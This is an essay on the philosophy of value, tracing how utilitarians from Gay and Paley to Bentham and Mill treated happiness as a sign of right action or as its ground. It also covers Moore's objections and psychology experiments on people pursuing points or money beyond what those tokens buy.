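# Mistaking a criterion of right action for the ground of goodness, in utilitarian ethics and in proxy objectives

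## Sign, ground, means, part and end

A falling barometer indicates a storm but does not cause it, so pushing the needle back up does not prevent the storm. Air pressure drops ahead of bad weather and moves the needle, so a sailor who watches it knows when to take in sail.

Ethics distinguishes the criterion of right action from the ground of goodness. A *criterion* is a feature by which people can pick out the right acts, whether or not it explains why they are right. The *ground* of something's goodness is the feature that makes it good. One feature might be both. But a quantity could also pick out the best outcomes every time without being what makes them good, and then anyone who took the criterion for the ground would be wrong about value while choosing correctly in every case. In 1903 the English philosopher G. E. Moore pressed this point about pleasure against Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian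 of the previous generation. Something similar happens when doctors, statisticians and the developers of AI systems measure one thing because they want another. This raises two questions. If a quantity reliably marks right acts or good outcomes, how far does that support the claim that it makes them right or good? And does it remain a reliable mark once people start to pursue it?

### Right acts and good outcomes

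Only acts are right or wrong, but outcomes, experiences and many other things can be good or bad. An outcome such as a mild winter can be good even though no one acted rightly to bring it about. An ethical theory that covers both rightness and goodness needs an account of how they are connected.

According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best results for all. This is a form of consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes as the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. Utilitarianism in this broad sense leaves open what makes results good. Classical utilitarians answered that question with hedonism.

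Moore's chapter *Hedonism*, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), defines hedonism as the doctrine that pleasure alone is good as an end, meaning good for its own sake. Someone who counts pleasure as one such good among several is not a hedonist, and Moore had no quarrel with that person. A hedonist, for his part, can perfectly well call honesty or money good, so long as he means good as a means: good because it brings about something else that is good. (The claim that people desire only pleasure is a different doctrine, psychological hedonism.)

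Together, the two views imply the familiar slogan that right acts are the ones that produce the most pleasure. If right acts have the best results, and results are better exactly when they contain more pleasure, then right acts produce the most pleasure. But if we start from the premises that right acts have the best results and that they always produce the most pleasure, it follows only that the best option open to a person is always the one that produces the most pleasure. This leaves open whether the pleasure is what makes that option the best.

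Suppose pleasure and knowledge could be measured in units, and one act would yield 10 units of pleasure and 4 of knowledge, while the only alternative would yield 7 of pleasure and 2 of knowledge. A hedonist compares 10 with 7. A pluralist, who thinks knowledge is also good as an end and simply adds the two, compares 14 with 9. They choose the same act. If pleasure and knowledge rise together in every choice that anyone ever faces, the two will always choose alike, and both can truthfully repeat the slogan. Their disagreement would show only in a choice that never comes up, such as one between the first act and an act that yields 11 units of pleasure and no knowledge. The hedonist would choose the new act, preferring 11 to 10, and the pluralist would choose the first, preferring 14 to 11.

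This is why people slip so easily from a claim about what marks right acts to a claim about what makes outcomes good. The slogan sounds like a complete theory and, on the supposition just made, gives the right answers whichever theory is true. Moore accepted most of the hedonists' practical conclusions and disputed only their reasons, since bad reasoning can reach a correct conclusion.

### Five relations to goodness

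"Because" needs some care when it is used to state a ground, since even a thing that is good as an end has a ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a conversation of the following kind to show where derived value stops. One answer to why it is good to help people in need is that it is good for them to have what they need. Someone may say that this is good because it gives them pleasure. If asked why pleasure is good, a hedonist will say that it just is, meaning that its goodness derives from no other good thing. But according to the hedonist, the experience is still good in virtue of being pleasant, so its pleasantness is the ground of its goodness, while the experience itself is the end.

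Being the ground is only one of the relations that a quantity can have to goodness. Four others matter as well.

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| The quantity indicates something good | A normal reading on a medical test indicates good health |
| It causes something good | Hours of exercise bring about good health |
| It is a necessary condition of something good | Without oxygen in the hall, nobody could enjoy the concert |
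| It is a part of something good | A second, different work makes the concert as a whole better |
| It is the ground of something's goodness | How pleasant an experience is, if hedonism is true |

One way to tell these apart is to imagine changing the quantity and as little else as possible. Forging the test reading doesn't change the patient's health. Adding exercise improves health after a while. Removing the oxygen stops the concert, but supplying more than people need doesn't improve it. Cutting the second work makes the concert poorer immediately, with no chain of causes in between. On the hedonist's view, making an experience less pleasant reduces its own goodness, without having to affect any further good.

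People readily mistake necessary conditions for ends. *Fitting-Attitude Analyses and the Relation Between Final and Intrinsic Value* (Dussault 2014) quotes Moore's warning against supposing that whatever "seems absolutely necessary here and now" for anything good is therefore good in itself. Necessary conditions also make poor signs. If a room has no oxygen, nobody in it can be enjoying a concert, but the presence of oxygen proves very little because most rooms have oxygen whether or not there is a concert.

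Dussault discusses an example from Roderick Chisholm. Contemplating a painting, contemplating an exact copy of it and listening to a piece of music might each have the same value on their own, yet the painting followed by the music is better than the painting followed by the copy. Moore called a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts an *organic whole*. Philosophers disagree about where the difference in value belongs, as in the case of John's pleasure at Mary's pain. On Moore's view, John's pleasure keeps whatever value it would have had alone, and the badness belongs to the whole. On the rival view, the pleasure itself becomes bad in that setting. Dussault thinks the rival view handles this case better and Moore's view handles cases like the painting and the music better, which seems fair. On either view, we cannot infer the value of a whole from the amount of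 one part it contains.

A quantity can stand in several of these relations at once. Exercise causes health and, because sick people tend to do less of it, also indicates health. But something can be a means to health without being a sign of it, or a sign without being a means. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have pneumonia. All 50 take an antibiotic, and a week later 40 of them are well, where only 15 would have been without the drug. The other 950 take nothing and stay well. The antibiotic is a means to health, since it accounts for 25 recoveries. But 80% of the people who took it are well, compared with 100% of those who didn't, so taking it is a sign of worse health. A clear chest X-ray, by contrast, is a sign of healthy lungs but does nothing to make them healthy.

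### The value of a sign

Patients are right to call some medical test results good, even though the results do not cause health and nobody wants them for their own sake. Bradley (1998), in *Extrinsic value*, called this *signatory* value, the value a thing has because of what it signifies. He distinguished it from instrumental value, which comes from a thing's causal relations, and from contributory value, which a thing has as part of a valuable whole. The test results show that a thing can be good without being good for its own sake or as a means, although many philosophers had written as if it could not.

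The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that derived value, which includes signatory value, adds nothing to the total value in the world, because it reflects the value of something else. For example, ten printed copies of a normal reading leave the patient no better off than one.

This matters for arguments about pleasure because "pleasure is good" can be true in more than one way. Someone who believes that pleasure only accompanies what is really good could still call it good, as a doctor calls a test result good. A hedonist might mistake this for agreement, and they could talk for a long time before noticing that they disagree.

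### Good as an end, and intrinsically good

Philosophers often write "intrinsically good" when they mean good as an end. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this habit conflates two distinctions. One is between ends, which people value for their own sake, and means, which they value for the sake of something else. The other is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which it gets from an outside source. These definitions don't guarantee that every end is intrinsically good.

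The confusion matters for hedonism. Suppose that listening to a certain song is good only if the listener enjoys it. Its goodness then depends on pleasure, so a philosopher who assumes that everything extrinsically good is a means will conclude that the listening is merely a means to pleasure. If we keep Korsgaard's contrasts apart, the listening could instead be good as an end, on condition that it pleases. Pleasure would then be necessary for the listening to be good, but it would not follow that pleasure is the only end.

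Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) argue in *A Distinction in Value* that the value of some ends depends on their relations to other things. Their best-known example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Her admirers value the dress because it was hers, which is a fact about its history and not about the cloth, but they do not value it as a means to something else. A wilderness that no human has touched is a similar case, since it would keep its value for people who could never visit it.

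They also find a flaw in one of Korsgaard's arguments. She held that the "source" of an end's value is the interest people take in it. But "source" may mean either the features for which the thing is good or whatever gives those features their significance. They compare this to chess, where the legality of a move depends on the position of the pieces, but human convention, which lies outside the board, sets the rules. Similarly, human desires might give a thing value because of features that lie wholly within it. In this report, "ground" always means the features for which the thing is good.

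One objection to these examples is that the true bearer of value is a state of affairs, such as the existence of a dress that was Diana's, which makes Diana part of the valuable thing rather than external to it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this gets the order of explanation backwards, since the existence of the wilderness is valuable only because the wilderness is. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, rejects the standard examples and holds that such objects cannot have value as ends.

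The dispute continues, and the expression "good as an end" is useful because it is neutral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore took a side by adding to the older notion of an end the claim that intrinsic value can depend only on a thing's intrinsic properties. His *isolation test*, which asks what value a thing would have if it existed alone, relies on that claim. If the dress is a genuine example, the test would miss its value, because in a universe containing only the dress, Diana would never have worn it.

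### Two uses of "criterion"

Moore used "criterion" to mean a sign. Many recent writers on utilitarianism use "criterion of rightness" to mean the feature that makes acts right. The sentence "producing the most pleasure is the criterion of right action" could therefore be a claim about how to recognise right acts or about why they are right. In this report, "criterion" has Moore's sense, and *standard of rightness* means the feature that makes acts right according to a theory.

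The word "criterion" can be ambiguous in older texts. In a passage that Moore quotes, John Stuart Mill claims to have shown that happiness is "one of the ends of conduct, and consequently one of the criteria of morality". "Criteria" here could mean signs of right conduct or what makes it right. In either sense, Mill infers that happiness is a criterion from its being an end. Moore objected to the opposite inference, from criterion to end.

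## Utility as a sign of God's will, from Gay to Bentham

Several of the first English utilitarians were clergymen who believed that an act is obligatory because God wills it. To find out what he wills, they asked which acts tend to make people happy. They therefore used utility, the tendency of an act to promote happiness, as a criterion in Moore's sense. Historians call this theological utilitarianism. Cole, in *Theological Utilitarianism and the Eclipse of the Theistic Sanction*, traces the tradition from John Gay's 1731 essay to William Paley's 1785 textbook.

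### Gay's chain

Gay taught Hebrew, Greek and church history at Cambridge. His essay, the only work he published, appeared anonymously as a preface to King's *An essay on the origin of evil*, whose title page describes it as a dissertation on the "Fundamental Principle and immediate Criterion of virtue". Lustila (2017), in *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, calls Gay the first utilitarian because no earlier modern philosopher had claimed that universal happiness is the aim of moral action.

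Gay used "criterion" to mean "a rule or measure" by which we know that a thing is of a certain sort. Moore later used the word in much the same way.

Gay defined obligation separately, as "the necessity of doing or omitting any action in order to be happy". He thought that four things could make an action necessary for a person's own happiness: the natural consequences of the act, the esteem of other people, the civil magistrate and God. A thief may escape the magistrate and keep his good name. Gay argued that only God can make a person happy or miserable in every case, so only God's authority obliges completely. He concluded that the will of God is the immediate criterion of virtue.

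The Victorian Web's *Common Ground* quotes in full Gay's account of how we can know what God wills. God is infinitely happy in himself, so (Gay seems to be thinking) he had nothing to gain by creating people. His works also show that he is good. He could therefore have had "no other design in creating mankind than their happiness". Since he wills their happiness, he also wills the means to it, including human behaviour. The happiness of mankind is thus the criterion of God's will, and so also of virtue, "but once removed".

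Suppose a farmer wonders whether he must warn a stranger that the bridge ahead has collapsed. A warning would tend to make people happier, so God wills that he give it. He is obliged to give it because his own happiness depends on doing what God wills, since God can reward or punish him for ever. The benefit to the stranger is only his evidence of what he is obliged to do.

Happiness comes into this argument twice, and Lustila concedes that using it to prove that happiness is the criterion of virtue may be somewhat question-begging. Cole notes that Gay sometimes means the happiness of mankind and sometimes that of the individual. If we keep the two apart, the argument is not circular. The farmer's own happiness explains why he is bound, and everyone's happiness shows what he is bound to do. But Gay assumes that only a person's own happiness can bind him. Lustila says in his defence that this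 was a fairly traditional view of obligation at the time.

Utility is also a different kind of sign from a barometer, since on Gay's account God commands certain acts because they make people happy. Utility is more like a dark cloud, which is a sign of rain and also produces it. So happiness does help to explain why an act is obligatory, although without God's authority it could not oblige everyone in every case. Nor did Gay think that happiness merely indicates good outcomes. If a good God wants people to be happy, that is presumably because happiness is good for them. (Whether it would be good if he had not willed it is an old question that the chain leaves open.)

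Treating happiness as a criterion also let Gay accommodate his rivals. Rationalists such as Samuel Clarke judged acts by their "fitness" to the nature of things, and Gay accepted fitness as a more remote criterion of virtue. This was consistent because two criteria can both reliably identify right acts, whereas two accounts of what makes an act right conflict if each is meant to be the whole explanation.

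### How the sign could fail

Gay's test works only if God wants human happiness above everything else, and many of his contemporaries denied this. Lustila notes that the claim put Gay at odds with Presbyterians and the Reformed tradition generally. The Victorian Web calls it "an enormous logical leap", because God might be good without ranking his goodness above his other attributes, such as justice. If God wants the guilty to suffer even when nobody benefits, happiness is an unreliable guide to his will.

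Joseph Butler, an Anglican moralist, made a subtler objection in his dissertation on the nature of virtue (1736). Lustila thinks it applies to Gay's position, whether or not Butler had read him. Butler argued that even if God aims only at happiness, it does not follow that God wants us to judge acts by how much happiness they produce. He thought it plainly vicious to take a man's earnings by fraud and give them to someone else, even if the recipient enjoyed them enough to make up for the victim's loss and no other harm resulted. God might have given people a conscience that condemns fraud whatever its results, perhaps because he foresees consequences much better than they do.

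This seems to me the weakest point in Gay's chain, or at least the hardest for a believer in a benevolent God to repair. Someone who wills an end need not want everyone else to aim at it directly. A theatre manager who wants the audience to escape a fire safely may order the ushers to stay at their doors rather than go wherever each thinks he would do most good.

### Paley's rule and Austin's index

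Paley, an archdeacon, based *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785) on his Cambridge lectures, and the university soon examined its students on the book. He defined virtue as benefiting other people out of obedience to God and in the hope of eternal happiness. Cole explains that, in this definition, the good of mankind is the subject of virtue, God's will is the rule, and everlasting happiness is the motive.

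Paley wrote that we can discover God's will without scripture by asking whether an action tends to "promote or diminish the general happiness". He admitted that this rule presupposes a God who wants his creatures to be happy, and he argued for that by elimination. God must have wished for human happiness, wished for human misery, or cared about neither. If he had wanted misery, he could have made everything taste bitter. If he had been indifferent, it would be luck that our senses give us so much pleasure. Paley added that the contrivances in nature serve useful purposes and do harm only incidentally, as with teeth, which are made for eating but sometimes ache.

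Paley held that a person is obliged when a command from someone else gives him a "violent motive" to act. A man must keep his word because God commands it and will reward or punish him after death. The usefulness of promises shows that God commands people to keep them, and up to this point Paley's position is the same as Gay's.

A few chapters later, Paley states that the utility of a moral rule "alone" constitutes the obligation of it. Taken literally, this contradicts his own definition, since a rule's utility is neither a command nor a threat of punishment. He probably meant only that no other feature of a rule, such as its age or popularity, gives God a reason to command it, given how much of the book depends on divine rewards. But the sentence is also easy to write by mistake, because if God commands all and only the useful rules, leaving him out never changes the answer to a practical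 question.

John Austin, a legal philosopher and follower of Bentham, was more careful. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he argued that duties come from commands. To command is to express a wish while being able and willing to harm whoever disregards it. On his account, God issued some commands in scripture, and people should follow those where they are clear. The rest are tacit. Austin reasoned that since God intends the happiness of all sentient creatures, he must have commanded useful acts and forbidden harmful ones, and that people can tell which are which by observing what acts tend to do.

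Utility is therefore the "index" to many duties, but Austin denied that it is their "fountain or source", because commands come from living, rational beings and a principle is not one. A clerk who knows that his employer wants the post to go out by noon can infer instructions that nobody has given him, but his duty to follow them still comes from his employer.

Austin also thought that God's commands are mostly general rules, so the index has to be applied to kinds of action. One person who evades a tax may do more good than harm, because he gains from it and the treasury loses very little. To learn whether God forbids this, we have to ask what would happen if people generally evaded taxes.

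### Bentham without the divine will

Austin was writing more than forty years after Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), so theological utilitarianism persisted alongside the secular kind. But Bentham had already rejected the inference on which Austin relied. In chapter 2 of the *Introduction*, he argues that, scripture aside, people who appeal to God's will are only presuming what it is, based on some other principle, so they must know whether an act is right before they can know whether God wills it. Gay had inferred from an act's usefulness that God wills it, and from God's will that it is virtuous, whereas Bentham inferred directly from its usefulness that it is right.

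The Victorian Web nevertheless finds the same benevolent God in Bentham, though in a less explicit form. It cites his remark that the dictates of religion would coincide with those of utility if people really believed God to be as benevolent as he is powerful. This interpretation reads too much into a conditional. Bentham says what would follow from that belief, but he does not base the principle of utility on it. The Victorian Web also quotes a later book that Bentham wrote with George Grote under the name Philip Beauchamp. That book is further evidence against this interpretation, because it uses happiness to judge religion. It argues that seeking God's favour will benefit mankind if believers picture him as beneficent, and will do harm if they picture him as capricious.

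Gay treated utility as a sign of God's will. His test could in principle give the wrong answer, because God might turn out to want something other than happiness. Bentham leaves God's will out and makes utility itself the standard of rightness. His test cannot go wrong in that way, since there is no further fact about rightness for it to match, but it also cannot be defended by showing that it reliably tracks something else.

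Without God, there is also no guarantee that virtue will make a person happy. Gay had argued that the good of mankind could not by itself oblige him to lay down his life, since dying would be contrary to his own happiness. John Brown, another clergyman, conceded that people often lose their health, fortune and friends by being virtuous. Cole quotes his conclusion that only belief in a God who rewards and punishes can convince people that their own happiness depends on that of others. Bentham kept Gay's four sources of obligation and called them sanctions, but he looked mainly to legislators to make harmful acts contrary to a person's own interest. A sanction gives someone a motive to act rightly, but it does not make the act right.

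Bentham draws a related distinction in the closing paragraph of chapter 2. People, he says, tend to confuse the motive that causes an act with the ground that warrants a legislator or bystander in approving of it. Only utility can be the reason why an act ought to have been done. Suppose a man reports a burglar to the police because he hates him, and the arrest prevents a dozen burglaries. Hatred explains why he made the report, but the reason to approve of it is that it prevented the burglaries. Even if he foresaw this, Bentham would say, the report may be perfectly right, but that doesn't make hatred a proper ground for acting, because the same hatred could lead him to report an innocent man.

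He also explains how the confusion arises. When people notice that a motive often leads to good effects, they transfer their approval from the effects to the motive, and then mistake the motive, which often accompanies right acts, for what makes them right. Gay had described a similar transfer in people's desires. According to The Victorian Web's *Utilitarianism as Part of the English Moral Philosophical Tradition*, he observed that people first want money for what it buys and end up wanting it for itself, a mechanism that John Stuart Mill later used in his proof of the principle of utility.

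### Confusion, or one principle with two jobs?

There is some evidence that Bentham made the same mistake about utility itself. The *Introduction* opens with the claim that pain and pleasure alone "point out what we ought to do", which sounds like a claim about signs. In the next sentence, pain and pleasure supply the standard of right and wrong. Later in the chapter, Bentham says that words like "right" and "ought" have a meaning only when interpreted by the principle of utility. Sidgwick saw that if "right" means "conducive to the general happiness", then calling the general happiness the right end of action means only that pursuing it is conducive to the general happiness. He thought this could hardly be the first principle of a moral system, and doubted that Bentham meant it.

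The evidence is thin for the historical explanation that Bentham inherited utility as a test for God's will and forgot what it was a test for. The Victorian Web traces a line from Gay through the psychologist David Hartley and Joseph Priestley to Bentham, but it mainly follows Gay's theory of how people come to associate ideas with pleasure. It also reports Élie Halévy's view that Bentham copied his opening sentence almost word for word from Helvétius, a French philosopher who was not a theologian.

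On the other reading, Bentham knowingly treated utility as the ground of right action. One feature can, without confusion, both mark right acts and make them right. He considered the will of God as a rival standard and gave reasons for rejecting it. He distinguished the cause of an act from the ground for approving it. He also acknowledged that the principle of utility admits of no direct proof, because a chain of proofs has to start somewhere. Someone who had mistaken a sign for a ground would be unlikely to notice that his principle now lacked a deeper justification.

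This second reading fits the *Introduction* better, but it doesn't justify the claim about the meaning of "right". It also doesn't settle what makes outcomes good, because the paragraph on motive and ground is about approving of acts. Bentham relied for that on a separate assertion in chapter 10, that pleasure is the only good, "or else the words good and evil have no meaning".

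## Means that become parts of the end in Mill

Bentham gave little argument for his claim that pleasure is the only good. Mill tried to do better in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He agreed with Bentham that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary way, but he thought there was also a wider kind of proof, in which a person offers considerations "capable of determining the intellect" to accept or reject a first principle. He gives his own proof of this kind in chapter 4.

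### From what people desire to what is desirable

The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it.
2. Each person desires his own happiness, by which Mill means pleasure and the absence of pain.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Happiness is therefore one of the ends of conduct.
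4. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and the parts of happiness.
5. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and promoting it is the test of all conduct.

Mill supports the opening claim by comparing it to the claim that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. Moore replied in *Hedonism* that the comparison fails because "visible" means able to be seen, whereas "desirable" means worth desiring, and people can have bad desires. Moore concluded that Mill had defined "good" as "desired" and so had committed the naturalistic fallacy, Moore's name for the mistake of defining goodness as some natural quality.

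But Mill wrote that desire is *evidence* of desirability, which makes desire a criterion in Moore's own sense. A doctor who thinks a rash is the only evidence of a certain infection isn't defining the infection as a rash. This reading answers the charge about definition but weakens Mill's proof. Evidence can mislead, as when people desire revenge. And if people desired only happiness, the lack of evidence that anything else is desirable would not be evidence that nothing else is.

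Some of Mill's text does support Moore. Near the end of the chapter, Mill says that to think of an object as desirable (apart from its consequences) and to think of it as pleasant are "one and the same thing". This is a much stronger claim than that one is a sign of the other.

Mill's move from each person's happiness to everyone's is a separate difficulty. If each of ten neighbours wants his own garden watered, it doesn't follow that any of them wants all ten watered. Even if the move works, it shows only that the general happiness is one good thing. Hedonism needs the further claim that people want nothing else for its own sake.

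### Virtue, money, power and fame

Mill knew that this further claim looks false. He says that people desire virtue as really as they desire pleasure, and that some want money, power or fame without thinking of what it will bring them. If desire is evidence of desirability, these desires are evidence that happiness is not the only end.

Mill answers by explaining how people come to have such desires. Coins are originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, except that they buy things. Suppose a young shopkeeper saves for a house and a comfortable old age. For years he thinks of money together with the things he means to buy, until the thought of money pleases him on its own. At seventy he may want very little that money can buy and still enjoy watching his savings grow. Mill observes that the desire to have money often keeps growing while the desires it once served fade. Gay had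 described this transfer, but Mill adds that the money has become part of the man's happiness, because having it makes him happy and losing it would make him unhappy.

Power and fame become parts of happiness in much the same way, though they also seem to give some pleasure from the start. In Mill's view, nobody originally wanted virtue except because it led to pleasure and, especially, protected people from pain. But someone who has come to love virtue for itself feels pleasure in having it and pain in falling short. If he felt neither, Mill says, he would want virtue only for its other benefits. Mill compares these acquired ends with music and health, which people want for themselves and not as means to a further thing called happiness.

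So the shopkeeper is no longer a counterexample, because the money he wants for its own sake is a part of happiness.

Mill thinks only some acquired ends deserve encouragement. The love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to others, so a utilitarian should tolerate it only until it does more harm than good. But he should encourage the love of virtue as much as possible. Mill still thinks that dispositions are virtues only because they promote happiness. A generous woman need not have this in mind, and Mill thinks it better if she loves generosity for itself.

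Mill also denies that everything people pursue without thinking of pleasure is part of their happiness. He says that the will grows out of desire but can outlast it, so habit can keep a person doing what he no longer wants to do. In his view, the fact that something results from habit is no reason to presume that it is good in itself. He applies this even to a settled will to do right, which he considers valuable because people need to be able to rely on one another and on themselves.

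### Moore on means and parts

Moore thought it was nonsense for Mill to call money a part of happiness. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore argued that coins, being physical objects, could not be part of a feeling, and asked whether Mill would maintain that the coins were actually in Moore's mind.

Behind the ridicule, Moore was making a serious charge, that Mill avoided a contradiction by pretending that whatever is a means to happiness is also a part of it. A hedonist must hold that everything apart from pleasure, including money and virtue, is good only as a means. But Mill had conceded that people desire money for its own sake, which by his own rule is evidence that money is good as an end. If Mill may count a means as part of happiness whenever people grow attached to it, then "only pleasure is good as an end" no longer rules anything out.

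A runner may come to love exercise for its own sake, but exercise is still a cause of health, not a part of it. Likewise, if happiness is a feeling that money produces, loving money for its own sake should not make money a part of happiness.

Moore traced the mistake to an ambiguity in the word "end", which can mean either what someone desires for its own sake or what is worth desiring for its own sake. A miser's gold is an end in the first sense. Association explains how he came to desire it, but doesn't show whether it is worth desiring.

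Moore also doubted that pleasure is what people desire, even in ordinary cases. In his example, a man thinks of drinking a glass of port, the thought pleases him, and he wants the port. The pleasure he already takes in the thought helps to cause his desire, but what he desires is the wine. Moore added that if the man desired only pleasure, nothing in the desire would direct him to port instead of wormwood. A hedonist can weaken this last argument by answering that the man wants port as a means to pleasure and has learned that port provides it. But the distinction between what causes a desire and what the person desires is sound, and Mill's remarks about pleasure often fit either.

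### Happiness as enjoyed activity

Moore's joke about the coins assumes that a pleasure is a sensation, separate from the activity that produces it. But people often call the activities themselves pleasures. Someone who lists gardening and chess among her pleasures means gardening and chess as she enjoys them. If happiness consists of pleasures in this sense, playing music can literally be part of it. The miser's case is a little harder, but Mill says that the "mere possession" of money makes such a man happy, so the part of his happiness would be his possession of the coins, as he enjoys it, and not the coins themselves.

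Several scholars have read Mill in roughly this way. Fred Berger, in *Happiness, Justice, and Freedom* (1984), took happiness in Mill to be a whole with varied components, not a sum of agreeable feelings. David Brink, in *Mill's Progressive Principles* (2013), argues that Mill's higher pleasures are valuable activities. This reading is the best reply to Moore. It fits Mill's insistence that happiness is "not an abstract idea, but a concrete whole", but fits less well with his definition of happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, unless "pleasure" has the wider sense there too.

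This reply is hard to reconcile with hedonism, however. Suppose one pianist enjoys playing a sonata alone at home, and another falls asleep and dreams of playing it, with exactly the same feelings. If only the feeling is good as an end, their afternoons were equally good, and the playing was just a means, as Moore said. If the enjoyed playing itself is good, the first pianist had something good that the second missed, so the value of his afternoon depends on more than how pleasant it felt.

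Using Korsgaard's distinctions, Mill could instead say that playing the sonata is good as an end on condition that the pianist enjoys it. This may be the most plausible view here, and perhaps Mill believed it. But a pluralist could accept it too, if he thinks that knowledge, music and friendship are worth nothing to people who take no pleasure in them. It also leaves the hedonist without a single quantity for measuring value, so he can no longer compare an hour of music with an hour of conversation just by asking which is more pleasant.

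The claim about desire also risks becoming trivial. If "a part of happiness" means only "something a person wants for its own sake", then it is true by definition that people want nothing else for its own sake, which gives hedonism no support. But Mill also thought that people always take pleasure in having such things or suffer from lacking them, which is a psychological claim and could be false. A dying woman might want her sons to be reconciled after her death, although she will never know whether they are. Mill would presumably say that the thought pleases her now. Moore could grant this and answer that the pleasure is at most the cause of her wish, since what she wants is the reconciliation.

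### The competent judges

A similar problem arises over Mill's claim that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so that some are better in kind than others. Bentham had held that pushpin, a children's game, is as good as poetry if it gives the same quantity of pleasure. To find out which of two pleasures is better, Mill would ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not out of a feeling of moral obligation, that is the more desirable pleasure.

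Mill adds that if these judges would not give up the preferred pleasure for any quantity of the other, its quality matters so much that quantity hardly counts. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* separate this refusal to trade from preference, and someone can have the preference without the refusal. They might prefer an hour of poetry to an hour of pushpin but happily exchange it for a week of pushpin.

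Mill's wording mostly suggests that the judges' preference indicates that a pleasure is better, rather than making it better. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, takes him to say that only the feelings and judgment of experienced people can measure the quality and quantity of pleasures. *A Defence of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* highlights his phrase "test of quality". Tests and measurements normally reveal something that was already true. Mill also lets the majority decide when the judges disagree, which is a sensible way to treat witnesses. His claim that there can be no appeal from their verdict is compatible with this reading, because a final court of appeal can be mistaken even though nobody can overturn its ruling.

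To separate the two answers, suppose 90 of 100 experienced judges prefer poetry to pushpin, and then a drug reverses the preferences of 60 of those 90 without changing what it is like to enjoy either. If preference makes a pleasure better, pushpin is now the better pleasure, because 70 of the judges prefer it. If preference only indicates which is better, the drug has made the evidence unreliable. Mill would surely have given the second answer. He thought that many people who give up their youthful love of art have lost the capacity for it through lack of time or opportunity, and he refused to count this as a deliberate preference for lower pleasures.

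If the preference is a sign, it must be a sign of something, and Moore argued that Mill had no good answer as to what. The judges might find poetry more pleasant. Mill seems committed to this, since he says that thinking of something as desirable and thinking of it as pleasant are the same thing. But Moore could not see how one experience could be more pleasant than another except by containing more pleasure, in which case the judges are measuring quantity and Mill has returned to Bentham's view. Otherwise, the judges must think poetry better without finding it more pleasant. In that case they cannot simply desire it more, because Mill thinks that people desire things in proportion to how pleasant they find them. They would have to be judging its value directly and counting something other than pleasure in its favour.

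Moore illustrates this with colours. If colour alone were good, nobody could have a reason to prefer red to blue, since each is as much a colour as the other. In the same way, if pleasure alone is good, the pleasure of poetry can be better than that of pushpin only if there is more of it. He also points out that a "sensual indulgence" consists of some bodily excitement and the pleasure it causes, so anyone who ranks it below an equal amount of another pleasure must be objecting to the excitement.

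Crisp (1997), in *Routledge philosophy guidebook to Mill on utilitarianism*, calls the dilemma an alleged one, and Mill does have a partial answer to it. "Only pleasures are good as ends" may be a claim about which things are good, or about what makes them good. At a dog show only dogs can win, but being a dog doesn't decide which of them gets the prize. Mill could consistently say that only pleasant experiences are good as ends, while how good each one is depends partly on its other features, such as how much thought it involves. But he could not then say that pleasantness is the only ground of their goodness, which is the part of hedonism that Moore was attacking.

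The judges' reasons might not support hedonism. Some would probably say they prefer poetry because intellectual activity is good, and not merely because it gives a good sort of pleasure. The Pomona notes suggest that Mill thought he remained a hedonist because he would not say this himself. He attributed the preference largely to a sense of dignity, which sounds more like a concern with how one lives than with how pleasant one's life is. If he trusts the judges about which pleasure is better, he needs to explain why he doesn't trust their reasons.

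### Points and performance measures

Mill accepted that whether people desire only happiness and its parts is a question of fact, and he proposed to settle it by observing himself and others. Psychologists have since tested one part of this question experimentally, namely whether people pursue a means beyond what it will get them.

Hsee and colleagues (2003), in *Medium Maximization*, studied what happens when people earn a *medium*, a token such as points or money that has no value in itself but can be exchanged for something they want. In one experiment, summarised in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students could work for six minutes to get a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or for seven minutes to get a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the six-minute task. For a separate group, the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one 100. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for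 vanilla and 100 for pistachio. Adding points raised the share choosing the longer task from about a quarter to over a half, although the work and the ice cream on offer were the same.

Three other studies in the paper found similar effects, which Hsee and colleagues attribute to several illusions. A hundred points looks better than 60 even if the reward it buys is no better. Points can also make an uncertain reward look certain, as when a worker is sure to earn 50 points but can spend them only on raffle tickets. And they can hide diminishing returns. If one, two and three hours of work earn 100, 200 and 300 points, the third hour looks as worthwhile as the first, even if those totals buy 10, 14 and 16 chocolates.

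Money has similar effects. Spiller and Ariely (2020) note that people respond to the face value of prices and wages even when their real value stays the same. They cite Hsee's experiments as evidence that when a medium is introduced, people attend to the medium itself, not only to how it affects what they finally consume.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on the person and the situation. Hsieh (2013), in *Means versus Ends*, tested it with a different choice from the original, using 69 people from an online panel. Each read an invented article arguing either that the economic marketplace is fixed or that people can change it. They then chose where to buy a three-year, $5,000 certificate of deposit, a savings product. A bank branch five minutes away offered $100 immediately, and one six minutes away offered $150 after three years. In a pretest with 74 other people, 86% had preferred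 $100 now to $150 in three years. For half of the participants, the branches instead offered 100 or 150 points, which could only be exchanged for the same rewards.

As Hsieh had predicted, the points had more influence on people who had read that the marketplace can change than on those who had read that it is fixed. The difference only just reached statistical significance (Z = 2.00), and the study had only 69 people in four conditions, or about 17 in each. This is weak evidence on its own, but Hsieh reports two further experiments. In one, people who believed that the marketplace is fixed also became sensitive to points once advertising drew their attention to the points.

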